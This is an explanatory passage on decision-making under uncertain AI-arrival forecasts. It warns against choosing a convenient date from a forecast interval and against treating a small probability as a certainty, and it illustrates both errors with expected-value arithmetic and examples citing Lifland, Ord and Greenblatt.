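The first error is to choose whichever date in the interval suits one's plans. Lifland's 80% interval for Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. A minister who wanted to delay spending might choose 2045 and point out that it falls well inside the range. But on Lifland's forecast, preparations that finished in 2045 would have at least a 50% chance of being too late. A campaigner who chose 2027 because it sounded urgent would make the same mistake.

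Ord's range of dates was still wide in August 2026. He told Wiblin, an interviewer for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that his median was 2038 but he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months. He again stressed that such uncertainty doesn't entitle people to pick the date they prefer.

The second error is to treat a small probability as a certainty because the stakes are high. In the example with a $500 million loss, the agency could prevent $300 million of damage if early arrival were certain. With a 10% chance, the expected saving is $30 million, so spending $200 million would be a mistake even though the possible loss is $500 million. The calculation already includes the full loss, and treating 10% as 100% overstates the expected saving tenfold.

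It can be reasonable to act on a small probability. Critics sometimes call such reasoning "Pascalian", after Pascal's wager, in which an enormous reward outweighs any doubt about whether it exists. Greenblatt has pointed out that people don't normally use the word for voting, or for supporting a policy that might reduce the chance of nuclear war, although one person's chance of making a difference is tiny, far below 10%.

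The second error causes harm when AI arrives late. A student who leaves a three-year degree because Automated Coder might arrive by June 2027 has a 90% chance of reaching that date with neither the milestone nor the degree. Campaigners who tell the public to expect AI by a certain year risk their credibility, and Ord advises them to avoid claims that would discredit them if AI takes longer.
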